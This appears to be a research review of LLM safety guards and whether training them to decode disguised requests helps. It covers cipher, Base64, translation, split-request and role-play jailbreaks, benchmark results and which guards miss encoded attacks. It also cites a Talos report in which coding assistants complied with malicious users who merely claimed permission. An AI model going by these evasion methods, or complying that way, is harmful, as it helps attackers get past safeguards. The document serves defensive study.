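Suppose *j* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.10. A guard that decodes 90% of the requests has a recall of 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.865. A guard with the same *j* and *b* that decodes only 20% has a recall of 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.27.

The same reasoning gives the false-alarm rate on benign counterparts. Let *f* be the share of plain harmless requests that the guard wrongly flags. If the guard decodes harmless and harmful requests equally often, and can't tell them apart when decoding fails, then

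false-alarm rate = *d*·*f* + (1 − *d*)·*b*.

The next table uses *f* = 0.02 and supposes that 1,000 encoded prompts arrive, 10 of them harmful. All the figures are illustrative.

| Guard | Recall | False-alarm rate | Harmful prompts caught, of 10 | Harmless prompts flagged, of 990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decodes 90%, flags 10% of the rest | 0.865 | 0.028 | about 9 | about 28 |
| Decodes 20%, flags 10% of the rest | 0.27 | 0.084 | about 3 | about 83 |
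| Decodes 20%, flags all the rest | 0.99 | 0.804 | about 10 | about 796 |
| Flags all encoded text | 1 | 1 | 10 | 990 |

A guard that flags all encoded text has perfect recall but raises 99 false alarms for each harmful prompt it catches. An operator might accept that if its users never send encoded text, but probably not if they paste in Base64 data or share puzzles.

Subtracting one formula from the other removes *b*:

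recall − false-alarm rate = *d*·(*j* − *f*).

Changing how the guard treats unreadable text moves recall and the false-alarm rate by the same amount. Only better decoding or better judgement of plain requests widens the gap between them. Under a strict limit on false alarms, *b* has to be close to zero. If the limit is 1%, (1 − *d*)·*b* can be at most 0.01, so undecoded requests add at most one percentage point to recall. The guard that decodes 20% of requests can then reach a recall of about 0.20 at best.

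The formulas also apply to a label-only guard, with *d* as the share of requests whose content it recovers internally. Unwrapping is therefore worth doing only if it raises *d* or brings *j* closer to the guard's recall on plain text. The formulas treat decoding as all or nothing, but a guard can judge a sentence correctly with a few letters wrong, so *d* should count every decoding that preserves the meaning, even if it isn't an exact match.

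### The pull towards likely text

Models make more decoding errors when the plain text is improbable. Prabhakar and colleagues sorted their strings by the probability a language model assigned them, from common words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw". GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 26% for improbable plain text to 70% for probable plain text. To illustrate the mechanism, they describe a model that decodes the letters S, T, A and Z in its steps but answers "STAY", because that is a word and "STAZ" is not.

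This tendency also corrects mistakes. With common words and a shift of four, GPT-4 made an error in the letters it wrote out in 74 of 100 cases, but still reached the right word in 34 of those. Real requests are mostly ordinary English, so a guard should benefit from some of these corrections.

Reasoning models show the same pattern, with higher accuracy. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on shift ciphers. The model's accuracy ranged from 47% on the least likely plain text to 92% on the most likely.

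In whole passages, the pull toward predictable text leads models to replace words. *CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on short texts in nine ciphers and found that they often wrote synonyms instead of applying the rule to each letter. Adding noise to predictable texts reduced Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 59% to 25%. Both chat and reasoning models often made errors on names.

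These errors are a problem for a guard because a rare name or technical term may be what makes a request harmful, and it is also the word a model is most likely to replace with a more common one. The resulting sentence would probably be fluent and harmless, so the guard would pass it. In the formula, this makes *b* lower for a guard that invents plausible text than for one that reports it can't read the prompt. A rationale format that let the guard write "not recovered" would at least distinguish the two cases.

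Longer requests are also harder to decode perfectly. If a guard gets each letter right 99% of the time, independently, it decodes a 15-letter sentence perfectly 86% of the time and a 100-letter one 37% of the time. Li and colleagues found a similar drop in most models. The score of OpenAI's o1 fell from 48% on texts averaging 70 characters to 34% on texts averaging 182, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's hardly changed.

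### Three kinds of transfer

A guard can encounter an unfamiliar cipher in three ways, each requiring something different from it. In the table, the guard has trained on reversed text and on a cipher that shifts each letter by three, and every test item hides the words "boil an egg".

| Kind of transfer | Test item | What the guard must do |
|---|---|---|
| New key for a known cipher | kxru jw npp | Find that the shift is now nine and apply the known procedure |
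| New cipher | obli na geg | Discover a rule it has never practised, here swapping neighbouring letters |
| New composition of known steps | jjh qd olre | Reverse the text, then undo the shift of three |

GPT-4's results on shift ciphers reflected both rule-following and memory. Accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12 and rose again towards 25, as expected if the model counts through the alphabet in whichever direction is shorter and sometimes makes mistakes. But accuracy jumped at 13, which should be the hardest shift for a model that counts this way. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) notes that people use this shift in online forums to hide puzzle hints, so it appears often in training data. McCoy and colleagues found that o1-preview did about equally well at shifts of 12 and 13 when the plain text was likely, but did worse at 12 when it was less likely.

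More explicit instructions seem to narrow the difference between common and uncommon cipher shifts. *Strategy-Induct* (2026), which has models write instructions for a task, reports its largest gains on uncommon shifts. It suggests this is because the instructions explain what to do when counting runs past the end of the alphabet. An unwrapping rationale could explain the same step. A guard that learns this general procedure should be able to decode new shifts, which a guard that has only memorised a table for a shift of three cannot do.

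Training a guard on one cipher gives it no direct knowledge of another, so with a new cipher it has to rely on its base model's abilities. CipherBank is a fair guide to how well that might work, because Li and colleagues designed three of its nine ciphers. The models were given three example pairs of plain and enciphered text before each test. On the three custom ciphers, o1 scored 50%, 12% and 30%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 5%, 58% and 39%. Llama 3.1 70B, larger than most guards, stayed below 1% on all three. Newer models do better, but a guard in use gets no example pairs.

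Telling the models which cipher was used raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy by 32 points and o1-mini's by 14, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by only 5, so identifying the cipher was a large part of the difficulty for some models. A rationale that begins by naming the disguise gives the guard practice at identifying it, but only for the ciphers in its training set.

A model that knows each step may still fail to combine them in a new way. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on two operations, shifting each letter 13 places in the alphabet and rotating the positions of the letters, with the intermediate steps written out. The models made no errors on combinations they had seen. After training on three of the four ordered pairs of operations, they got 0.01% of cases right on the fourth. Their written reasoning in those cases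 matched the correct steps, but the final answers were wrong. They scored zero on operations absent from training.

These are tiny worlds with only two operations, so the collapse is probably more extreme than it would be in a pretrained guard. However, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B showed similar trends after fine-tuning on the same kind of data. Zhao and colleagues also found that the model quickly learned the unseen operation once it made up about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data. A developer could therefore train a guard on a new cipher soon after discovering it, but that would not prepare the guard for the next one.

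*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a richer set of 24 string operations. A model fine-tuned on correct written reasoning for chains of three operations solved 4.8% of unseen chains of four. Supervised training on written steps, the usual way to teach a guard to write rationales, therefore did little for new combinations. Reinforcement learning on single operations raised the score to 14.8%, and reinforcement learning on chains of three raised it to 42.6%. The reward depended only on the final string, as it would for a guard rewarded for recovering the stored plain text.

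Other studies mostly agree that models need examples of combination.

- *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports about 40% to 48% accuracy on chains of four string operations after supervised training on composed examples. Further reinforcement learning raised this to about 50% to 61%, while reinforcement learning without the composed examples stayed below 3%.
- In *Select and Improve* (2026), which used chains of arithmetic problems, reinforcement learning extended the chains only if the earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part problems.
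- *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on single skills left a model close to its starting point when a task required switching between skills.

*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. Its tests required models to combine remembered facts with facts from the prompt, and models that first learned the separate skills could then learn to combine them in new ways through reinforcement learning. Undoing layered ciphers looks more like the string tasks, so it is safer to include some requests with two layers of disguise in a guard's training. None of these studies trained a guard or had a model judge whether a request was harmful.

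### Translation and shared representations

A guard's success on translated requests could have an explanation other than unwrapping. A multilingual model may already represent harmful requests in much the same way whatever language they are in. A guard trained only to label English requests could then label German ones without writing out a translation.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, offer evidence for this in chat models. They translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages and recorded the models' internal activity. For each language, they subtracted the average activity on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. This gave a refusal direction, which separates prompts the model tends to refuse from prompts it tends to answer. The directions were nearly parallel across languages.

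Verdicts can be less accurate in some languages even when the directions are parallel, because the two groups of prompts can still overlap. Wang and colleagues measured the overlap with the silhouette score, which is higher when points lie close to their own group and far from the other. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.50 for English but only 0.22 for German, 0.23 for Chinese and 0.24 for Thai. In Gemma 2 9B, the gap was small, with 0.31 for English and 0.29 for German. A threshold fitted to English would still separate the groups in the right direction in the other languages, but it would make more errors there, especially in a guard built on Llama.

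Yoruba doesn't fit the pattern. The chat models were much less likely to refuse harmful requests in Yoruba, yet its silhouette score in Llama was 0.32, higher than German's. Well-separated groups therefore don't guarantee that a model will refuse harmful requests.

The study probably overstates the similarity somewhat. Before computing each direction, it excluded harmful prompts that the model was not inclined to refuse in that language, so the comparison covers cases where safety training had already carried over. The study also cautions that models encode harmfulness and refusal differently, which matters here because a guard judges harmfulness. Still, the results offer a plausible way for label-only training to extend to new languages, but there is no comparable way for it to extend to a cipher that the model can't read.

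Unwrapping could still help when harmful and harmless requests overlap in the original language, because it translates the request into English, where the two groups separate better. The guard would have to translate the original language well but judge requests in it poorly, and a guard that barely knows the language would do both badly.

### Predictions for each kind of wrapping

For ciphers and encodings, training a guard to unwrap requests should help most, compared with training it on labels alone, when the cipher was in the training set but the key is new, as long as the base model can apply the procedure reliably. Both kinds of guard should do poorly on a new cipher unless the base model already knows the rule. When a request is disguised in several layers, unwrapping should help mainly if the guard practised some combinations in training, and reinforcement learning on the recovered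 text should increase the advantage.

When a request is disguised by translation into a widely used language, a guard that writes out the hidden request should score about the same as one that doesn't, because what a guard learns from labels in one language can transfer to others through shared representations. Unwrapping may help in languages that the guard can translate but in which its representations of harmful and harmless requests overlap. It should help little in languages the guard can barely translate.

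When a harmful request is split into labelled strings, the guard can recover it by joining them. This is a short symbolic task, and the procedure stays the same when the number or order of the pieces changes. Writing out the request should therefore help the guard judge it, and the skill should carry over to new arrangements. The gain should be smaller when a user spreads a task over several innocent-looking questions, because there is no exact text to rebuild and the guard has to infer the user's purpose.

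When a request is disguised as role-play, both guards can read the prompt, so extra computation should add little. This fits Sprague and colleagues' finding that chain-of-thought brings near-zero gains outside symbolic tasks. Any benefit would have to come from practice at stating what an answer would give the user, which could reduce false alarms on genuine fiction as much as it raises recall.

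## How existing guards handle wrapped requests in benchmarks and in use

Most published tests compare finished guard models, which differ in size, training data and base model as well as in whether they write anything before the verdict. So these tests can show how badly current guards handle wrapped requests, but not how much unwrapping would help. Developers' accounts of deployed systems also describe an option the benchmarks leave out, in which an operator flags the disguise itself without finding out what it hides.

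### TRACE

TRACE, which Wu and colleagues published in August 2026, tests 18 guards on 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese. The unsafe prompts come from S-Eval, a collection covering nine risk categories and ten attack strategies. The safe ones come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The researchers drew a random 1% from each combination of source, language and risk category.

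Four chat models then answered the prompts. Two were ordinary safety-trained models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, and two were copies edited to suppress refusals. All four write out their reasoning before they answer, so the guards had a prompt, a reasoning trace and a final answer to judge. There are 5,000 complete sets of these three.

Three stronger models (DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-Plus and Kimi K2.5) labelled every item by majority vote and quoted the words that justified each label. If no quotation from the majority matched the text, people labelled the item. People also relabelled 1,000 random items, and their labels mostly agreed with the benchmark's, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.84.

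The guards averaged an F1 of 75.8 on prompts, 70.5 on final answers and 66.3 on reasoning traces. PolyGuard 8B did best on prompts (91.2). It misjudged between 9% and 10% of the safe prompts, and between 9% and 10% of the unsafe ones. YuFeng-XGuard 8B did best on answers (86.1) and traces (84.3). On prompts, 17 of the 18 guards scored higher in Chinese than in English. This fits the expectation that a widely used language is a weak disguise, but F1 also depends on the share of unsafe prompts, which may differ between the two languages.

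### The enciphered prompts

One of the ten strategies encodes the request, for example with a Caesar cipher or Base64, and tells the chat model to decode and answer it. The table shows F1 on all prompts and then on the encoded prompts alone.

| Guard | Explains its verdict | All prompts | Enciphered: prompts | Enciphered: traces | Enciphered: answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 7B | no | 39.9 | 0.0 | 34.0 | 2.8 |
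| Llama Guard 2 8B | no | 70.5 | 47.5 | 54.7 | 41.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | no | 48.4 | 37.1 | 44.6 | 33.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | no | 73.1 | 55.0 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | no | 66.5 | 49.4 | 8.6 | 15.6 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | no | 49.4 | 47.3 | 55.5 | 40.1 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | no | 60.5 | 47.3 | 55.5 | 40.1 |
| WildGuard 7B | no | 86.4 | 0.0 | 22.7 | 2.9 |
| NemotronGuard 8B | no | 86.0 | 28.6 | 5.6 | 8.3 |
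| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | no | 85.5 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | no | 88.3 | 24.8 | 0.0 | 5.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | no | 88.4 | 43.5 | 3.7 | 5.7 |
| PolyGuard 0.5B | no | 83.5 | 2.3 | 38.2 | 42.3 |
| PolyGuard 8B | no | 91.2 | 4.6 | 15.3 | 29.9 |
| Octopus 14B | yes | 82.6 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 18.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | yes | 87.0 | 15.2 | 3.7 | 8.1 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 0.6B | yes | 88.2 | 46.0 | 5.5 | 11.1 |
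| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | yes | 88.3 | 48.4 | 38.9 | 35.2 |

Llama Guard 3 8B scored 55.0 on enciphered prompts, the highest of any guard and 5.6 points ahead of Llama Guard 4. Its lead comes entirely from the English prompts. On the Chinese prompts it scored 40.0, while four other guards scored 66.7. PolyGuard 8B, the best guard overall, fell to 4.6. Qwen3Guard 0.6B and 4B scored 0% on reasoning traces because they caught none of the unsafe ones.

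Llama Guard 3's first place is odd, given how few enciphered requests it blocked in the tests by Zhang, Feng and colleagues. The plain-language instruction to decode and answer may itself have triggered the guard.

The two ShieldGemma models are the best clue to what these scores mean. They differ in size and in overall performance, yet on the enciphered subset they have identical scores in every column. Two guards that flagged everything would produce exactly this pattern. Such a guard has perfect recall, and its precision equals *p*, the share of items labelled unsafe, so

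F1 = 2*p* / (1 + *p*).

An F1 of 47.3 then gives *p* = 0.31. If the ShieldGemma models did flag everything, only about 31% of the enciphered prompts are labelled "unsafe", although all come from S-Eval's attack prompts. Some of the decoded requests may be mild enough to count as safe. The three labelling models may also have failed to decode many of the prompts, especially since Wu and colleagues limited the models' output to 1,024 tokens. The human check covered a random sample of the whole benchmark, so it is weak evidence about the labels in this small part.

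This would be a serious problem for anyone using TRACE to test unwrapping. If every request in the subset is in fact harmful, a guard that decoded and flagged them all would score 47.3, the same as a guard that flags every request regardless of content, and would rank below Llama Guard 3.

The subset also lacks benign counterparts to its enciphered attacks. WildChat's safe prompts are in plain text, so the only enciphered items labelled "safe" are attack prompts that the labelling models judged harmless. A developer can't use them to measure how often a guard would flag a harmless puzzle in Base64. The lookalike-letter test by Zhang, Xu and colleagues included benign counterparts as a control, but it tested chat models rather than guards.

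### Guards that explain their verdicts

The four guards that write explanations averaged 86.5 on all prompts, compared with 72.7 for the other 14. On enciphered prompts their advantage disappeared, with averages of 27.4 for the four and 27.8 for the others.

These averages can't isolate the effect of reasoning. The guards that don't explain include Llama Guard 1, a 2023 model with about 14,000 training examples, while YuFeng-XGuard is a 2026 model with 2.8 million. A guard may also write its explanation after the verdict, too late to affect it.

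Qwen3Guard 8B and YuFeng-XGuard 8B are a fairer comparison, because both started from Qwen3-8B and only YuFeng-XGuard gives explanations. YuFeng-XGuard scored 48.4 on enciphered prompts and 38.9 on the reasoning traces, compared with 43.5 and 3.7 for Qwen3Guard. But YuFeng-XGuard also trained on more than twice as many examples, and Wu and colleagues warn that data quality and training details could account for differences between the two. Its score on enciphered prompts is also within about a point of what flagging everything would score. Size alone can matter as much as explanations. Among the Qwen3Guard models, none of which gives explanations, the score on enciphered prompts rose from 2.4 at 0.6B to 43.5 at 8B.

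Octopus scored zero on TRACE's enciphered unsafe prompts, even though it explains its verdicts and its developers trained it on 200,000 samples from S-Eval, the source of those prompts. The 1,024-token limit also applied to the guards, and it may partly explain the poor result of gpt-oss-safeguard, which does reason before it answers. A guard that decodes a long prompt letter by letter could reach the limit before it gives a verdict.

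Wu and colleagues also measured whether the explanations pointed to the right words by counting the tokens each one shared with the quoted evidence. The best guard scored 11.7 out of 100 on prompts. In one failure, gpt-oss-safeguard took a comic fictional frame at face value and called an unsafe prompt harmless. In another, Octopus gave the right verdict but its explanation missed the evidence. The low scores probably exaggerate the problem, since a good explanation may paraphrase the evidence. The measure would be misleading for enciphered prompts. The evidence has to be an exact quotation from the prompt, so an explanation that gave the recovered request in plain English would share almost no tokens with it.

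### Why one guard rarely covers every attack

Wang and colleagues sort attacks into five families: prompts written by hand, prompts found by automated search, prompts generated by another model, "implicit" attacks that conceal the request, and attacks spread over several turns. The implicit family includes ciphers, translation and splitting a request within one prompt, while splitting a request across messages counts as an attack over several turns.

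A guard's design limits which disguises it can catch. Some early guards measure perplexity, which is how unpredictable the text is to a language model. This works when an automated search has left a string of gibberish in the prompt, but Wang and colleagues note that it is limited to attacks of that sort. A perplexity filter would probably also flag Base64, whether the encoded text was harmful or harmless, but it would pass a harmful request written as a fluent story. Other guards look for harmful phrases, which a cipher removes and a paraphrase can avoid.

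In their survey, Wang and colleagues distinguish guards that examine single tokens, whole prompts or whole conversations. Only guards that examine whole conversations can rejoin a request split across messages. Wang and colleagues also list explainability as a property of guards, but warn that written reasoning may add reasoning errors and give attackers a new target.

### Anthropic's classifiers and the flagging of ciphers

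*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) is the largest published test of label-only training on disguised requests. The team, at Anthropic, trained an input classifier for prompts and an output classifier for answers. They began with a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics in plain language, and had a model write examples for each. They then translated and paraphrased the examples, applied known disguises, and combined several of these transformations. Both classifiers judge without writing a rationale. The input classifier outputs a single token, and the output classifier gives a score after each token of the answer, so the system can stop a reply midway.

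Sharma and colleagues tested the classifiers on 5,681 attempts to extract chemical-weapons information, disguised with techniques and transformations absent from the training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of these attempts with its ordinary safety training alone and more than 95% with the classifiers added. The classifiers also raised the refusal rate on 5,000 conversations from normal traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased compute use by 23.7%.

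This is good evidence that a guard system can resist new disguises without rationales. It is weaker evidence that the input classifier learned to recognise new disguises, because the 95% figure is for the whole system. The output classifier did better on held-out attempts than on familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest this was because the answers were not especially unusual, even though the prompts were new, and because many of the new disguises made the chat model answer badly, in ways that looked suspicious. The input classifier, however, lost accuracy on held-out disguises, though larger classifiers lost less.

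More training data and more kinds of transformation generally improved detection at a fixed false-positive rate. A developer with a label-only guard can therefore expect some gain from adding disguised requests to the training set. Sharma and colleagues also compared their classifiers, built on the small Claude 3.5 Haiku, with the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted to reason step by step before judging. The trained classifiers were more robust and raised fewer false alarms. Sonnet wrote more than 230 tokens per verdict on average. Because Sonnet was prompted rather than fine-tuned, the comparison doesn't show what training on rationales would do.

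The input classifier is instructed to flag any conversation in which the user tries to teach the AI a cipher or a new language, whatever the hidden content is, and any text too obscure to understand. It therefore doesn't need to decode a request in a novel cipher before flagging it. It has learned to flag the disguise itself, which is the shortcut that benign counterparts are supposed to prevent.

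This rule may be a reasonable choice for a company guarding against chemical weapons. It adds little to the overall refusal rate because few people teach chatbots ciphers. But the refusal rate among those who do could be very high, and Sharma and colleagues don't report one for harmless enciphered prompts. They do show that a low average can hide high error rates on some kinds of prompts. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from a general knowledge test and 26% of those from a graduate-level one. The rule also doesn't help with requests in ordinary Spanish or inside a story, where the classifier still has to judge the content.

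### Judging the prompt and the answer together

Further testing showed that separate classifiers could each miss a request whose meaning depended on both the prompt and the reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced them with an "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt and then keeps reading as the chat model answers. The exchange classifier was the existing input classifier, reused without new training.

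They expected the change to help with split requests in particular. A chat model often puts the pieces back together as it begins to reply, so the guard can read a request that is already partly unwrapped. The result looks like the ciphers that the classifier has already learned to block.

Cunningham and colleagues then reduced the computation required. They first used a small classifier to screen every exchange and pass suspicious ones to a larger classifier. Later they replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the chat model's internal activity. In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system decides using a weighted average of the two scores. The table shows results from paid testers who tried to defeat each version. A serious failure is a technique that drew substantially detailed answers to more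 than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Serious failures | Attempts | Normal traffic refused | Computing cost (first system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then larger | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

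The last three systems had between one and five failures each, too few to rank them with confidence. But the table indicates that Anthropic reached low failure and refusal rates with a small fraction of the original compute, again without rationales.

The probe might also help with ciphers that only the chat model can read, since a model that understands a request well enough to answer it should carry some trace of the content in its internal activity. Cunningham and colleagues found that the mistakes of the probe and the external classifier were less correlated than those of two external classifiers, which is why combining the probe with the classifier helped. They don't break the results down by disguise, so it is still a guess that the probe helps most with requests the classifier can't decode.

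### What OpenAI reports about a reasoning guard

gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025, works quite differently. The operator writes a policy, and the guard reasons about whether a piece of content breaks it. There are two versions, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, and anyone can download them. They descend from an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, OpenAI trained that tool by reinforcement learning on policy-labelling tasks, with rewards for consistent judgments.

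OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) includes an internal test in which a model must label content correctly under several policies at once. The 20B guard got 43.6% of items fully right, the general-purpose model it was built from got 32.1%, and Safety Reasoner got 52.2%. The guard and the model it was built from both reason, so the difference between them comes from training on the task.

OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can beat gpt-oss-safeguard, and that reasoning takes too much time and computing power to use on all content. Its *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the model for subtle subjects, for risks with few labelled examples, and where speed matters less than a good explanation. Internally, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content its reasoning guard, Safety Reasoner, examines. If a request is wrapped in a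 cipher that the fast classifier can't read and doesn't treat as suspicious, Safety Reasoner never receives it.

The gpt-oss-safeguard report has no results on how well the models classify wrapped requests. Its tests with disguised prompts and with 14 languages had the models answer users, which OpenAI advises against. The closest evidence is the 20B version's low score on TRACE's enciphered prompts.

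The report also found that the models' written reasoning can contain invented material, including policy language that the operator never supplied. A guard that invents policy might also invent a decoding. The report found, too, that the models were generally worse than their parent models at following the operator's instructions when a user's message contradicted them. A guard that unwraps a request copies the user's instructions into its own reasoning, so it needs to be especially good at not obeying them.

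### Prompt logs from real attackers

Researchers choose which ciphers to put in a benchmark. TRACE's ten strategies, for instance, reflect what S-Eval's developers chose to include, and don't show how often each one occurs in use. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an August 2026 analysis from Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence group, examines what some malicious users typed. Coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor leave logs of prompts on the machines that run them, and Talos collected a large number of these logs from people engaged in fraud, intrusion and similar work.

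The analysts found that users mostly just said they had permission or owned the system in question, and the model complied. Some users split a task across sessions or had the model role-play a persona. The analysts found no sophisticated encoding.

When a user adds only a claim of permission to a request, the request is still in plain words, so a guard trained to unwrap has nothing to recover. A harmless example is "I manage this allotment, so tell me how to reset the code on the shed." The guard's rationale could usefully note that nothing in the conversation confirms the claim, but the guard would also need a policy for unconfirmed claims, which it wouldn't learn from practice with ciphers.

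The logs provide little evidence of how common wrapping is overall, because Talos describes cases without giving a total or rate. The sample also favours careless people, since the logs became available through their mistakes, and someone who enciphers a request may also delete the record. All the logs come from software and security work, where an honest professional might make the same request and a claim of permission is much more plausible than it would be in a request about chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues' testers, who were paid to extract information about such weapons and knew how the defence worked, did try encodings.

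Disguising a request can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one disguise and 32% under another. Someone who needs working code over a long session therefore has good reason to use plain English for as long as it succeeds. Ciphers may be absent from the logs because these users met little resistance, and that could change if guards became better at stopping plain requests. For now, the logs are a reason to care about split requests and personas at least as much as ciphers, even though unwrapping has its clearest theoretical advantage against ciphers.

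## Controlled comparisons of rationale training and label-only training

To test unwrapping fairly, researchers would train several versions of one guard from the same base model, on the same labelled prompts and for the same number of passes. Besides GuardReasoner's developers, three groups have trained guards with and without rationales in roughly this way. These three groups disagree about whether rationales help on ordinary prompts. None of them used rationales designed to recover a hidden request or ran a separate test on enciphered prompts. No published study seems to have tested whether a separate guard trained on decoding rationales handles encodings left out of training better than one trained only on labels.

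### Four versions of one guard

A full test needs four versions. The table shows how each would train on the harmless question "How do I bake bread?" with every letter shifted four places along the alphabet.

| Version | Input | Training target |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | Lsa hs M feoi fvieh? | safe |
| General rationale | Lsa hs M feoi fvieh? | The user wants everyday household advice, which the policy allows. Verdict: safe |
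| Unwrapping rationale | Lsa hs M feoi fvieh? | Each letter stands four places too far along. Moved back, the text reads "How do I bake bread?" The policy allows this. Verdict: safe |
| Labels with plain text supplied | Lsa hs M feoi fvieh? Plain text: How do I bake bread? | safe |

The last version also receives the correct plain text during testing, so it has nothing to decode. Its recall is roughly the most that perfect decoding could achieve. Suppose that, at a 1% false-positive rate, recall is 0.30 with labels only, 0.35 with general rationales, 0.60 with unwrapping rationales and 0.90 with the plain text supplied. Unwrapping rationales would close half of the gap between 0.30 and 0.90. Only 0.05 of that gain would come from writing a rationale of any kind, and better decoding might still add as much as 0.30.

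Even with the same number of passes through the data, the two versions train differently. The unwrapping version predicts dozens of target tokens for each prompt and the label-only version predicts just one, so a learning rate that suits one may not suit the other. Researchers should tune each version separately and train it from several random seeds.

The number of ciphers in the training set matters too. *ALICE* (2025) describes an 85-million-parameter network that solves substitution ciphers, in which each letter of the alphabet stands for another. With the total amount of training fixed, the network solved unseen ciphers almost perfectly after training on about 1,500 different ones, but not after training on 1,000. A pretrained guard may need fewer, but an experiment with three or four training ciphers could find no transfer in any version because the guards had seen too little variety.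 With 750 or 1,000 ciphers, the network's accuracy on unseen ones was high early in training, then fell and only partly recovered, so the result could also depend on when the researchers stop training.

### LeanGuard

The cleanest comparison of labels with general rationales is Na's, from June 2026. Na used GuardReasoner's training corpus (127,465 examples in this study), whose rationales discuss harm but have no explicit decoding step. Na trained two versions of each base model for one pass through the data, one to produce the rationale and the verdict and the other to produce only the verdict. Na trained every version from three seeds and averaged F1 over three tasks: detecting harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals.

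| Base model | Parameters | F1 with rationales | F1 with labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-base | 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT-large | 395 million | cannot write rationales | 82.90 |

The standard deviation across seeds was at most 0.4, so the two Llama scores are effectively equal. T5, an older and smaller model, did much worse with rationales. Na suspects this is because T5 was trained on correct text but then had to continue from its own flawed text, and treats the result only as supporting evidence. Na's LeanGuard is built on ModernBERT, an encoder, which reads the whole input at once and outputs a label without writing any text. LeanGuard's score shows that a small label-only guard can be good enough, but not that its design is better, because ModernBERT was pretrained more recently than the other models.

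The Llama result conflicts with GuardReasoner's ablation, in which rationales raised the 1B guard's score from 74.7 to 81.0. Na started from the same base model, used nearly the same data, and got 81.42 from labels alone. GuardReasoner's developers most likely trained their label-only guards poorly, in which case much of the benefit they attributed to rationales came from a weak baseline. Na also tested the released 1B GuardReasoner model, which had gone through more passes and a round of preference training. It scored 82.05, only 0.63 more than Na's guard scored after one pass on labels.

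Some of Na's broader claims have less support. Na extends the conclusion to 3B models, but at that size compares only the released GuardReasoner (82.50) with the encoder, not two versions of one base model. Na also argues that heavier reasoning guards are not more robust to labelling errors. LeanGuard held up well, with an F1 of 80.56 after Na corrupted 30% of its training labels, but Na never trained a rationale guard on corrupted labels for comparison.

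The benchmarks also limit what the comparison can show about disguised requests. When Na projected the encoder's internal activity onto a single line, harmful and harmless inputs separated well, with an AUC of 0.926, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LeanGuard also matched GuardReasoner 1B while reading at most 512 tokens of each input. Most test items are therefore short, or show early and openly whether they are harmful. Some are reworded or set inside a story, but Na ran no separate test on encoded text.

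Na acknowledges that the benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help, and they contain few of the multi-step decisions where Na expects it to. The Llama comparison is therefore good evidence that general rationales add little on readable prompts, but it provides almost no evidence about whether rationales help models unwrap disguised requests.

### Whether the verdict depends on the rationale

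Na presents evidence that a reasoning guard usually settles its verdict in advance. Na fitted a classifier to the guard's internal activity at the moment of the verdict, then applied it to an early token of the rationale. The classifier's confidence that the input was harmful was about 0.67 at both points. Na also had the guard write several new rationales for each input and took a majority vote of the verdicts, which changed the verdict on only 5.08% of inputs.

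The resampling result can't show that a rationale is idle. Let ŷ(*x*, *r*) be the verdict that the guard gives on input *x* after rationale *r*. Resampling estimates how often

ŷ(*x*, *r*) ≠ ŷ(*x*, *r*′),

where *r* and *r*′ are both rationales that the guard would naturally write for *x*. A guard that decodes reliably will recover "How do I bake bread?" every time. The new rationales then differ only in details, and the verdict stays the same even if the guard could never have reached it without the decoded sentence. Someone who works out 17 × 24 on paper twice will get 408 both times, but that doesn't mean they could have done it in their head. A guard that can't decode at all and always answers "safe" would also have a low rate of changed verdicts.

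A better test is to change the decoded text in the rationale and check whether the verdict changes. Researchers can leave the enciphered question about bread in the prompt, replace its decoded version in the rationale with a harmful request, and let the guard continue from there. They can also put the decoded question about bread into the rationale for an enciphered harmful request.

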